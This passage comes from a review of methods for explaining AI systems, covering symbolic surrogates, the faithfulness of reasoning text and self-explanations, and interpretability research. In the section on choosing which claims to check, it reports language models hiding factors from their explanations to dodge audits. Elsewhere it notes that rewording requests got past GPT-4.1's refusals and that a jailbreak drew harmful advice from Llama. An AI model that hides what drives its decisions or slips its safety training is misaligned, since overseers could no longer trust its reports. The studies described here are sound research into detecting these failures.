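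The models express risk in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A change of 1 in log-odds moves a risk of 50% to 73% or 27%. There were three kinds of flaw:

- The model underestimated the log-odds by 1 for a particular group, such as patients over 75 with a certain symptom.
- The effect of an established risk factor was the wrong way round.
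- The log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times. With its only tool, it could run calculations and get the model's predictions for any patients it made up. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

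GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. The three misses were all on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but it was written for these kinds of flaw and given a list of established risk factors. Neither result shows how well an examiner would find a kind of flaw it had not been told to look for.

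The other problems it reported were much less useful. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass, typically a jump of about 0.15 in log-odds, which would move a risk of 50% to 54%. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the check couldn't find in the model at all. The lists were also longer for the models without planted flaws, averaging 17 problems compared with 10. A user who received only the list would have trouble telling a sound model from a faulty one. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each report against the model before anyone reads it, which requires only more queries.

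The audit also shows that an accurate description of a model may not be true of the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight original models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk by more than expected. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

### How small is a model with 128 terms?

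In each run, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate, a formula that adds up weighted terms. Each term is an input, a product of two inputs, or a function of an input that bends at a chosen value. These surrogates had a mean $R^2$ of 0.976 against the models they described, compared with 0.959 for surrogates that the researchers fitted in a standard way. However, they were longer, with a median of 128 terms rather than 42.

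The fit was worst for neural networks, averaging 0.941. Seeing the network's weights hardly helped, raising the average from 0.947 to 0.951 for the two networks without planted flaws.

Liu and Yang say the long surrogates can be tested, though a clinician couldn't read them at a glance. They suggest that a shorter surrogate would be less faithful, but the study doesn't show how much less, because GPT-6 Astra could use as many terms as it needed and nobody asked it for the best formula with 42 terms.

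Whether 128 terms is too many also depends on the question. Suppose a doctor asks how the prediction would change if a patient didn't have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Terms that don't include atrial fibrillation stay the same, so the answer can leave them out. In a typical surrogate, about 25 of the 128 terms are products of two inputs, so its 25 inputs appear about 153 times in total, or about six times each. The answer to the doctor's question might therefore need around six terms. Explaining why this patient's risk is higher than another patient's could involve most of the formula, because the two may differ in many ways.

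The same is true of planning rules. The Freecell model has 2,000 possible entries, but a missing precondition is just one entry. A large model can give short answers if a program picks out the relevant part. The user then never reads the whole model and has to rely on tests of its accuracy. An average such as $R^2$ only weakly supports a single answer, since a formula that fits most patients well can still be far off for an unusual one.

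### A complete model or a fragment?

Learning a complete model can take surprisingly few questions. The interrogation algorithm learned all the rules of its Sokoban game in about 200 questions, while the search for one missing precondition in Montezuma's Revenge took about 100 samples in the hardest case. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the sampling method explains part of the gap. The Montezuma's Revenge search used a random walk, which often reaches states that reveal nothing new, while the interrogation algorithm chooses questions on which its candidate models disagree.

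A program that builds fragments on demand could choose its questions in the same way. Suppose ten concepts were false when a move failed, exactly one of them caused the failure, and each can be switched on separately in the simulator. The program could switch on half of the suspects, see whether the move works, and keep halving the list until it finds the cause, which would take at most four questions. At that rate, the 535 questions needed for a complete Freecell model would be enough for about 130 separate explanations. In many games, though, concepts can't be switched on separately, so the program would need more questions.

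Once someone has a complete model, they can use it without access to the agent. A planning program can run any foil in it, look for a better plan or check whether the agent could ever reach a dangerous state. A fragment that covers only one failed move isn't enough for such a search. A complete model also helps people who don't yet know what to ask, a problem that Verma and colleagues say is common among people new to an AI tool.

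The interrogation algorithm learns only the preconditions and effects of actions. Its model could explain why the robot can't open the locked door without the key, but not why kicking the door in is a worse plan, because that depends on action costs. A fragment can also work when no complete model of the required form exists. The algorithm's rules can't contain "or", so they can't cover the whole game in which a sword protects the character from skulls, but a fragment for the first screen can leave the sword out.

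Updates to the agent are a bigger problem for a complete model than for fragments built on demand. After an update, the old model still gives answers, with no sign that some are now wrong. A fragment describes the new agent if the system builds it after the update instead of reusing a saved one. Fragments are the better choice for an agent that changes every week and gets a few questions a month.

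After an update, the examiner may be able to repair its old model instead of learning a new one. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) present a way to do this in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*. Their example is a rover that used to collect rock samples with a half-charged battery but needs a full one after an update. Watching the rover might not reveal this, because recordings don't show what it can no longer do. In their formal version of the example, five entries in the model change, all for the same action. A model the size of the one for Rovers has 1,476 entries, so relearning them all would mostly confirm what the examiner already knew.

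Nayyar and colleagues' program compares the old model with a few recordings of the updated agent to find entries that may have changed, and then asks about those. If the agent always takes the shortest plan, the program can also detect a lost ability, because a longer route than the old rules would need suggests that an action on the shorter route has probably stopped working. They report that the work required is proportional to the amount of change and much less than starting again. However, they assume that the old vocabulary is still adequate. If the update also stopped the rover from collecting rocks in the cold, and the user had no word for temperature, the program couldn't write the new rule.

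## Can a language model state its own rules instead?

The agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban can't talk, so something else has to describe their behaviour. But if a bank uses a language model to assess loans, a rejected applicant can ask it why and get a fluent reply in familiar words. A separately learned symbolic model then seems unnecessary, as long as the reply accurately describes the language model's behaviour.

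How to check what a model says about its decisions depends on the kind of text it writes. Many models produce *reasoning text* before they answer. An explanation comes after the answer, when someone asks for it. A stated rule, such as "approve anyone who earns at least $40,000 and has missed no payments", gives a definite answer for new cases, so a program can apply it to them and compare the results with the model's decisions.

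### Reasoning text before the answer

Reasoning text usually makes a model's answers more accurate and reads like a person thinking aloud, but it is hard to check because English has no fixed definition of a valid reasoning step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models to reason in a formal notation.

The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The search algorithm A* solves such mazes by keeping a list of cells to explore and always exploring the most promising one next. It can print a line whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, and the full printout is called a *trace*. The researchers trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and a correct path. A checking program then replayed the traces the models wrote and rejected any with an illegal step, such as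 exploring a wall.

A model trained on mazes without loops solved 80% of new mazes of this kind, and 98% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. For a model trained on cave-like mazes with loops, the figures were 56% and 81%.

Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze, but kept the correct path. The models learned to write traces unrelated to the maze they were given, and none of these traces was valid.

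| Training data | Mazes without loops solved | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths with matching traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Paths with traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Text can therefore improve an answer without describing how the model reached it. Training for accuracy doesn't necessarily fix this. Reinforcement learning raised the cave model with matching traces from 56% to 89% accuracy, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

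These small models wrote no English, but Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model. The experiment doesn't show that all reasoning text is meaningless, since the model for mazes without loops nearly always wrote a valid trace when its answer was right. But even a valid trace might not explain the answer, because the checker tests whether A* could have produced the trace, not whether the network used it to find the path.

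In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) conclude that users shouldn't read reasoning text as an explanation. Kambhampati had earlier argued, in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca*, that machines should communicate in human symbols. The two views are compatible because writing in English doesn't ground the words. One example in the newer paper is the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote in the middle of a solution. A person says "aha" after a sudden realisation, but for R1 the only change is one more word in its input. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to what users can learn from such text, and they don't object to research on how it helps the model.

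Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that the text isn't a faithful explanation, but they offer an account of what it does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nothing carries over to the next step except the text so far:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\oplus$ appends the new token. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word before each reset. You would write whatever you needed to continue, possibly in a private code, and leave out most of your thinking.

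Their other example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a formula produces each number from all the earlier ones. To calculate 42, a program might first write down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs these numbers, but they don't reveal the formula. Another program might add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, so its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24. Anyone who took these for the values the program was using would be wrong.

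Notes like these can still help someone predict the result. If the first program wrote 13 instead of 14 by mistake, a reader who knew the formula could work out that its next number would be 40. Reasoning text may likewise help with prediction even when it describes the computation poorly. The best evidence for this comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), who mainly studied explanations written for users but reached the same conclusions with reasoning text. How much it helps also depends on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the usefulness of reasoning text for predicting whether an answer was correct changed substantially with the reader's ability and with how much of the prompt the reader could see.

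### Explanations after the answer

Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. One of their tasks was to decide whether a patient has heart disease:

1. A language model reads a description of a patient, gives an answer and explains it.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age.
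3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts the answer for the new patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model gives its answer for the new patient, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

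NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 33%.

The tests covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 37%. By topic, NSG was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). No explanation could have removed all the errors, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would have given an NSG of 78%, but the explanations gave only 36%.

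Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers infer that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. A model could also have an advantage because it can consult its own reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models don't write any, and their own explanations still did better by 1.7 points.

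This advantage is small, since explanations by outside models reached an NSG of 28% to 33%, about nine tenths of the score for the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply by working out why someone might give that answer.

Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the men and women changed places.

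Other tests have been less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations of models' behaviour "in the wild" didn't help predictors when they came from models that hadn't been trained to explain themselves. Training helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations became confident and specific while often being wrong. The paper suggests that the results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. Mayne and colleagues described patients and employees with short lists of named features, so an explanation only had to pick the ones that mattered. In an open conversation, an explanation first has to find the right features, which is similar to the problem a system faces when its vocabulary is missing a word.

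The predictors in both studies were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also had people make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe their results as positive, but note that they cover only one subject area.

### Testing a stated loan rule

Suppose a bank's language model approves a loan for someone who earns $50,000, has missed no payments in the past year and lives in the north of the city. When the bank asks for its rule, the model replies that it approves applicants who earn at least $40,000 and have missed no payments. The rule fits on one line of code:

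```
approve = income >= 40000 and missed_payments == 0
```

An examiner makes three copies of the application and changes one fact in each. The model assesses each copy in a new conversation, so it can't refer to the rule it stated.

| Change to the application | Rule's answer | Model's answer | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income falls to $35,000 | reject | reject | yes |
| One missed payment | reject | reject | yes |
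| Address moves to the south of the city | approve | reject | no |

The change of address refutes the rule, because the model's decision depended on something the rule leaves out. The two matches are weak evidence for the rule, since almost anyone would guess that a lower income or a missed payment counts against an applicant. Mayne and colleagues therefore compare each prediction with one made without the explanation.

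The mismatch could be a fluke if the model's answers vary. The examiner can check by repeating the test. If the model would normally approve this application nine times in ten, the chance of three rejections in a row is one in a thousand.

If the model had approved the application with the new address, the rule would have passed all three tests but could still be wrong. The results would fit any income threshold above $35,000 and up to $50,000. They also wouldn't show whether the conditions interact, for example if a missed payment has no effect when income is above $100,000. A batch of random applications, like the random examples used to check Horn rules, gives a better idea of how often the rule fails.

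A rule that passes such tests is a local symbolic model. Because the language model proposed it, the bank doesn't have to search through a list of candidates, and the rule may contain words that nobody had thought to put in the vocabulary. The bank still has to test the rule against the model's behaviour and check that the model, the examiner and the applicant use "missed payment" in the same sense. The rule describes only the language model's own decisions. If the same model explained an Atari agent, it would be an outside observer, like the one that writes programs for ROTE.

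### How well stated rules match behaviour

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) ran this kind of comparison with GPT-4 in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They showed it coloured shapes, some of them labelled with a made-up word such as "wudsy", and it had to work out what the word meant, such as "blue or small". GPT-4 labelled new shapes and stated its rule, which the researchers converted into a Python program.

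The programs agreed with 96.3% of GPT-4's labels when the hidden rules used only "and", "or" and "not", and with 95.5% in a sample of harder rules, which compared the shapes with one another. But GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the hidden one in only 44% of the easier cases and none of the harder ones. For example, when the hidden rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4's rule was "large and blue". Its rules described its own labelling much better than the task, as an explanation of the model should.

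However, asking for the rule may have changed the labelling. In the last quarter of the easier tasks, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of shapes correctly when nobody asked for a rule and 93.4% when Loo and colleagues asked for one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the general problem that asking for an explanation can influence the decision being explained.

A language model can also state different rules while making the same decisions. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports two calls to a language model with identical input. The model gave the same answers to the test cases both times, but its two stated rules disagreed on 450 other possible inputs. The test cases could not have shown which rule, if either, was right.

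Rules about broad areas of behaviour seem to do worse. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models when they would refuse requests in 45 categories of harm. Another model sorted the replies into absolute refusals, refusals with stated exceptions, refusals that also depend on how the request is framed, and policies too vague to test. A program then compared the testable rules with the models' responses to actual requests.

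| Model | Categories with a rule too vague to test | Agreement between rules and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 29% | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.245 |

GPT-4.1's rules were about the subject of a request, but its refusals depended heavily on the wording. It refused 67% of the harmful requests in their original form but only 23% of the altered versions.

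The scores are less informative about whether models understand their own exceptions. Every violation involved a clearly harmful request, and all the testable rules predicted a refusal for these requests. A model that refused everything would therefore have matched any of the rules, and o4-mini, which had the highest score, also refused most often. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models under test, also sorted the rules. Mittal's results are good evidence that models break absolute rules they claim to follow, but weaker evidence about rules with conditions.

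### Training a model to report on itself

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, while others chose between things like loans or holidays. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

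The researchers then estimated the weights behind GPT-4o's new choices and asked it, in separate conversations, what weights it was using. The correlation between the two was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. For GPT-4o without the training it was 0.10, so common-sense guesses don't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. It also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for choices involving new characters whose preferences GPT-4o had never learned.

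A correlation of 0.74 means that the reported weights account for about 55% of the variation in the real ones. That would give a loan applicant a fair idea of the main factors, but any single weight could be quite inaccurate. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o finds the weights by introspection. Learning to make the choices may also have taught it to describe itself in a way that matches them.

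In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question much closer to a user's "what if?". They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and if so, to what. The copy got both parts right on 83.4% of new questions. A Llama model with the same training did so on 58.1%, and Qwen3-8B without the training on 8.9%. The untrained model predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half of them.

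Strictly speaking, the trained copy describes the original model, not itself, because training changed the copy. Li and colleagues also warn that people should always check such reports with experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

A language model that can answer questions about what influences its decisions may still explain those decisions poorly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence on a model's decisions from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the influential factors when asked to explain a decision in prose. A user who wants to know whether a missed payment affected a decision may do better to ask whether the decision would change without it than to ask for a general explanation.

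### Choosing which claims to check

Testing a factor takes several queries, so an examiner who can run only a limited number might check only the factors the model reports as important. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that checking only those factors can reward a model for leaving others out of its report, if the model is trained or scored on the results.

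In this set-up, the model gives each factor an importance between 0 and 1. The examiner replaces the factor several times and records the share of replacements that change the decision. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported importance and this share. Suppose replacing the applicant's address changes the decision half the time, and the examiner tries three replacements. The observed share will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an honest report of 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083. If the model reports 0 instead, the examiner doesn't check the address, so there is no penalty.

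The remedy is to choose some of the checks without looking at the report. For the bank, this means testing the address even though it isn't in the stated rule. In a simulation, an agent that always maximised its score reported 63% of factors truthfully when its reports determined which factors were checked. Reserving a tenth of the checks for factors chosen independently of the reports raised this to about 98%. Real language models also switched between hiding and reporting factors when Zhang and colleagues showed them the payoffs, but they adapted much less when they had only a description of the checks.

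## Should the machine or the human do the work?

When a bank tests its model's stated loan rule, the model writes the rule, an examiner picks the test cases, and someone at the bank decides whether to trust the result. Kambhampati et al. and Sreedharan et al. argue that the machine should do most of this work, for the sake of the people who ask the questions.

### The argument from burden

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

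1. People need to be able to question an AI system's decisions, and sometimes to contest them.
2. If a task involves a sequence of decisions, answering only with raw material such as replays and saliency maps puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people.
3. People shouldn't have to learn the system's internal representation instead.
4. The system must therefore build a model in words its users already know, and answer from that.

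Sreedharan and colleagues write that the onus of making decisions interpretable "should fall squarely on the AI systems".

Most people would agree that they should be able to question a machine's decisions. Whether they should have to learn its representation is a matter of values. Kambhampati and colleagues start from the principle that interaction between people and AI should benefit the people, though they accept that a machine that knows more than its users may have to teach them. Experiments can test only the claim about burden.

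The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Designers could also satisfy the premises by building a system that makes its decisions in familiar words from the start, or an outside examiner could satisfy them by building the explanatory model.

Even on this view, people have to supply the words. Before Sreedharan and colleagues could collect concepts for Sokoban, they had to teach the participants what a concept was, using Pac-Man and three examples. They admit that supplying every concept could be taxing for one user, and suggest a shared database of common concepts for each task. Kambhampati and colleagues add that this would spread the work over all the systems that use the database. But a shared database loses part of the benefit of using the user's own concepts, because a user who counts corner squares as "next to" the box would get answers based on someone else's meaning.

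### What the user studies measured

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their explanations on 100 students. In the first study, each student saw a plan, a foil and two explanations of why the foil was worse, and chose the more useful explanation. For foils that failed, the first explanation showed the action that failed and the state it failed in, while the second gave the missing precondition. Nineteen of 20 students preferred the second.

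For foils that cost too much, students compared an explanation that listed the exact cost of every step with one that used abstract cost functions. In the paper's main table, 16 of 20 students preferred the abstract cost functions, but in its appendix the number is 14. If students chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so the preference is statistically significant only if the main table is right. The paper reports a p-value of 0.03, which matches neither count.

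These choices are weak evidence about burden. Students preferred the precondition explanation because it gave a reason, which the other left out, and they can prefer an explanation without understanding the task any better. They also rated their chosen explanations only 3.5 out of 5 for completeness in the precondition study and 3.2 in the cost study. The few who commented mostly wanted more information about the rules, such as which moves would have worked.

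The second study used the Sokoban game with the switch and measured performance. The researchers promised a bonus to the fastest players. Every impossible action brought up an explanation and restarted the game. The researchers told the saliency-map group that the maps marked the areas an AI agent would focus on.

| | Missing precondition in words | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 23 | 25 |
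| Average time | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |
| Average time divided by average steps | 1.2 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

The players with maps took about one and a half times as many steps but three times as long. This fits the claim that maps take more effort to interpret, although nobody measured effort directly.

However, the comparison was uneven because one group was told that the switch had to be on, while the other got only a clue from a map that could not state this. Sreedharan and colleagues chose saliency maps because they knew of no other method that could explain this situation without extra knowledge of the task. The maps were therefore a reasonable practical alternative, but the comparison doesn't show whether pictures are more of a burden than words. A test of that would give both groups the same information. One group could read a sentence about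 the switch while the other saw two pictures, one of the box moving with the switch on and one of it stuck with the switch off.

The times also varied a lot. The 95% margin around the map group's average was 62 seconds, which implies a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. Times below the three-minute limit couldn't vary that much, so some players must have gone well over it, and a few very slow ones could account for much of the gap. The researchers also discarded 12 of 60 responses because the players hadn't confirmed looking at the explanation, which may have removed people who found it too confusing to bother with. All the players were students learning one hidden rule in one small puzzle.

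Other studies suggest that the type of picture matters. The pictures that Singh and colleagues generated helped people work out what had gone wrong for an agent, but saliency maps again did badly in the experiment with captioned photographs.

Verma and colleagues compared two levels of detail for describing what a game character can do. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and explained the rules of their Zelda-like game. Half the participants then read what each of five keys does. The other half read descriptions of the six capabilities that the program had discovered, such as defeating Ganon. Everyone answered five questions, each of which showed two pictures of the game and asked how the character, Link, could get from the first situation to the second. After exclusions, 41 people remained in the key group and 43 in the capability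 group. The capability group was faster on all five questions and more accurate overall.

The capability group could think in larger steps, while the group given key presses had to follow long strings of them through the maze. Both groups read plain English, so the use of words doesn't explain the capability group's advantage. The result supports describing behaviour at the level of "defeat Ganon", whether a person or a machine writes the description.

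Some participants also misunderstood descriptions written in plain English. Before answering the questions, the capability group chose a short name for each description from eight options. Everyone chose the intended name for four of the six capabilities, but 16% thought the description of picking up the key meant breaking it.

The most direct measurement of burden comes from Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). They trained four small language models to answer questions such as where a person worked at a certain time, using four kinds of reasoning text: the text that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote, summaries of that text, explanations of it, and short correct reasoning produced by a script. R1's own text gave the most accurate answers for every model except Qwen3-8B. The script's text helped least.

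Four groups of 25 people then read one kind of text each and rated it from 1 to 5:

| Text | "I understood the reasoning" | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own text | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summaries | 4.55 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanations | 4.27 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Script's text | 4.56 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The text that most improved the models was therefore the hardest for people to read. All four kinds were in English, so familiar words alone don't make an explanation easy. Length may matter more, since the prompt for the summaries asked for fewer than 100 words. The differences in effort and frustration between R1's text and the summaries or explanations were statistically significant, but the differences in mental demand weren't. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the text that helps the model.

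These three studies are good evidence that raw machine output can be a burden. But none of them compared a replay with a symbolic rule that contained the same information, which is the comparison needed to test the argument. All three also came from Arizona State University, where Kambhampati and colleagues developed the argument, so tests by other groups would be useful.

### Reading the network directly

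Some researchers do learn the network's own representation. For a language model, they can draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In outline, it works as follows:

1. Researchers train a more readable component to imitate the blocks that contain the network's neurons, and put it in their place. This gives them a *replacement model*.
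2. They run a prompt through it and trace how strongly each *feature*, a unit of the readable component, influences other features and the output.
3. They remove the features with little influence.
4. They look at texts that activate each remaining feature, group features with similar meanings into *supernodes*, and name the groups.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a heavily pruned graph of Google's Gemma-2-2B model has 42 features. One supernode represents Texas, which doesn't appear in the prompt. The model seems to compute the state first and then its capital.

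A missing precondition can't show in this way how a network arrived at an output. But the work is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate of one to two researcher-hours to annotate a graph fully. Anthropic reported that understanding a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

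Reading the network still requires a small symbolic model. The replacement model is a surrogate, the graph covers a single prompt, and the supernodes are symbols that a researcher has named. The graph differs from a local symbolic model mainly in that it describes internal steps instead of the consequences of actions, and uses the researcher's vocabulary instead of the user's. A user who asks why the character didn't go left would still need the graph translated into their own terms, and it wouldn't show what happens if the character does go left.

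Software can now do most of the grouping. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few extra prompts about relevant concepts. The paper tested the labels with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and its groups did better than random groups and groups matched for influence. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what affects them and what they affect, then has a language model write and score the descriptions. It found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safety training) that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice.

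Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it, groups the descriptions and then tidies up the groups. This costs about five cents for a small graph. The method found the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. In two of the others it missed relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less likely and amplifying it made the answer more likely, so these groups influenced the output. But for arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew was there.

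Patel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. At five cents per graph, this costs about $50, whereas a person taking one to two hours per graph would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another model chose ten graphs for the researchers to read, and two of these were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the text didn't mention water, which suggests the model was already preparing to name a river.

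### Models that people can read from the start

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that designers should avoid opaque models where the stakes are high, rather than explain them afterwards. Rudin's main objection to separate explanations is that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Anyone looking for a fault also has to check two models instead of one.

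One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a model that has only three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The two models were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

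$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to improve accuracy by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

A short model also gives people fewer chances to make a mistake. If a clerk mistypes 1% of inputs, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three inputs.

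Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations meant to imitate the whole original model, not to every partial explanation. For example, "opening the door requires the key" can be exactly true without covering anything else the robot does. A local symbolic model can therefore be incomplete without being wrong, as long as people use it only within its region.

Her other main objection, that an explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them, is harder to answer. She describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation based on race could match the model's predictions quite accurately even though the model never uses race. The rule that the door opens when the light is on is wrong in the same way.

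Rudin's alternative works best when the inputs are already meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences. She reports that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data. An agent that receives the pixels of a game is a harder case, although she says that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also acknowledges that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. For high-stakes decisions, she considers the consequences of a flawed model worse than this extra effort.

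Rudin suggests shifting the work onto the companies that sell the models. Under the proposed rule, no company could deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Designers have since tried to build readable language models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model that can trace each word it produces to concepts, the prompt and its training data. An ordinary language model turns its final internal state directly into a prediction. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes an added layer that rewrites this state as a weighted sum of concept vectors, and only the sum goes on to the output. People can see which concepts contributed to a word and turn them up or down.

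Steerling-8B performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as training computation increased about a thousandfold. This is evidence against the common assumption that interpretable models must perform worse. But the network that computes each concept's activity is still a transformer, the standard design for language models. A loan applicant might learn that the concept "missed payment" led to the word "reject", but not what made that concept active. The applicant might also understand a concept differently from how the model uses it.

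### An examiner with no stake in the answer

The system's owner doesn't have to control the machine that does the work. One reason to keep the machine independent is the risk of confirmation bias, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn about. If an owner chose explanations by how much users liked them, the system would learn to produce the explanations users already expected.

People often can't tell when this happens. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, readers rated the script's reasoning 4.84 out of 5 for consistency with the facts, but they couldn't check whether any model had used it. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives an example of reasoning that doesn't support the answer. A small Llama model, trained on incorrect reasoning, had to say where else a man worked while he was at a university in 1965 and 1966. It cited his job at an air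 force college in 1959, then correctly named a museum in Armenia. An owner could replace this reasoning with a neat sentence about the museum, which users would probably prefer, but it wouldn't explain any better how the model found the answer.

Owners may also have little reason to look for errors. Rudin points out that companies can profit from a model without being responsible for the quality of its individual predictions. An owner can even rig an explanation method's output, as Slack and colleagues showed with LIME.

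Verma and colleagues argue that questioning an agent through a simulator would support regulation while leaving the company's code private.

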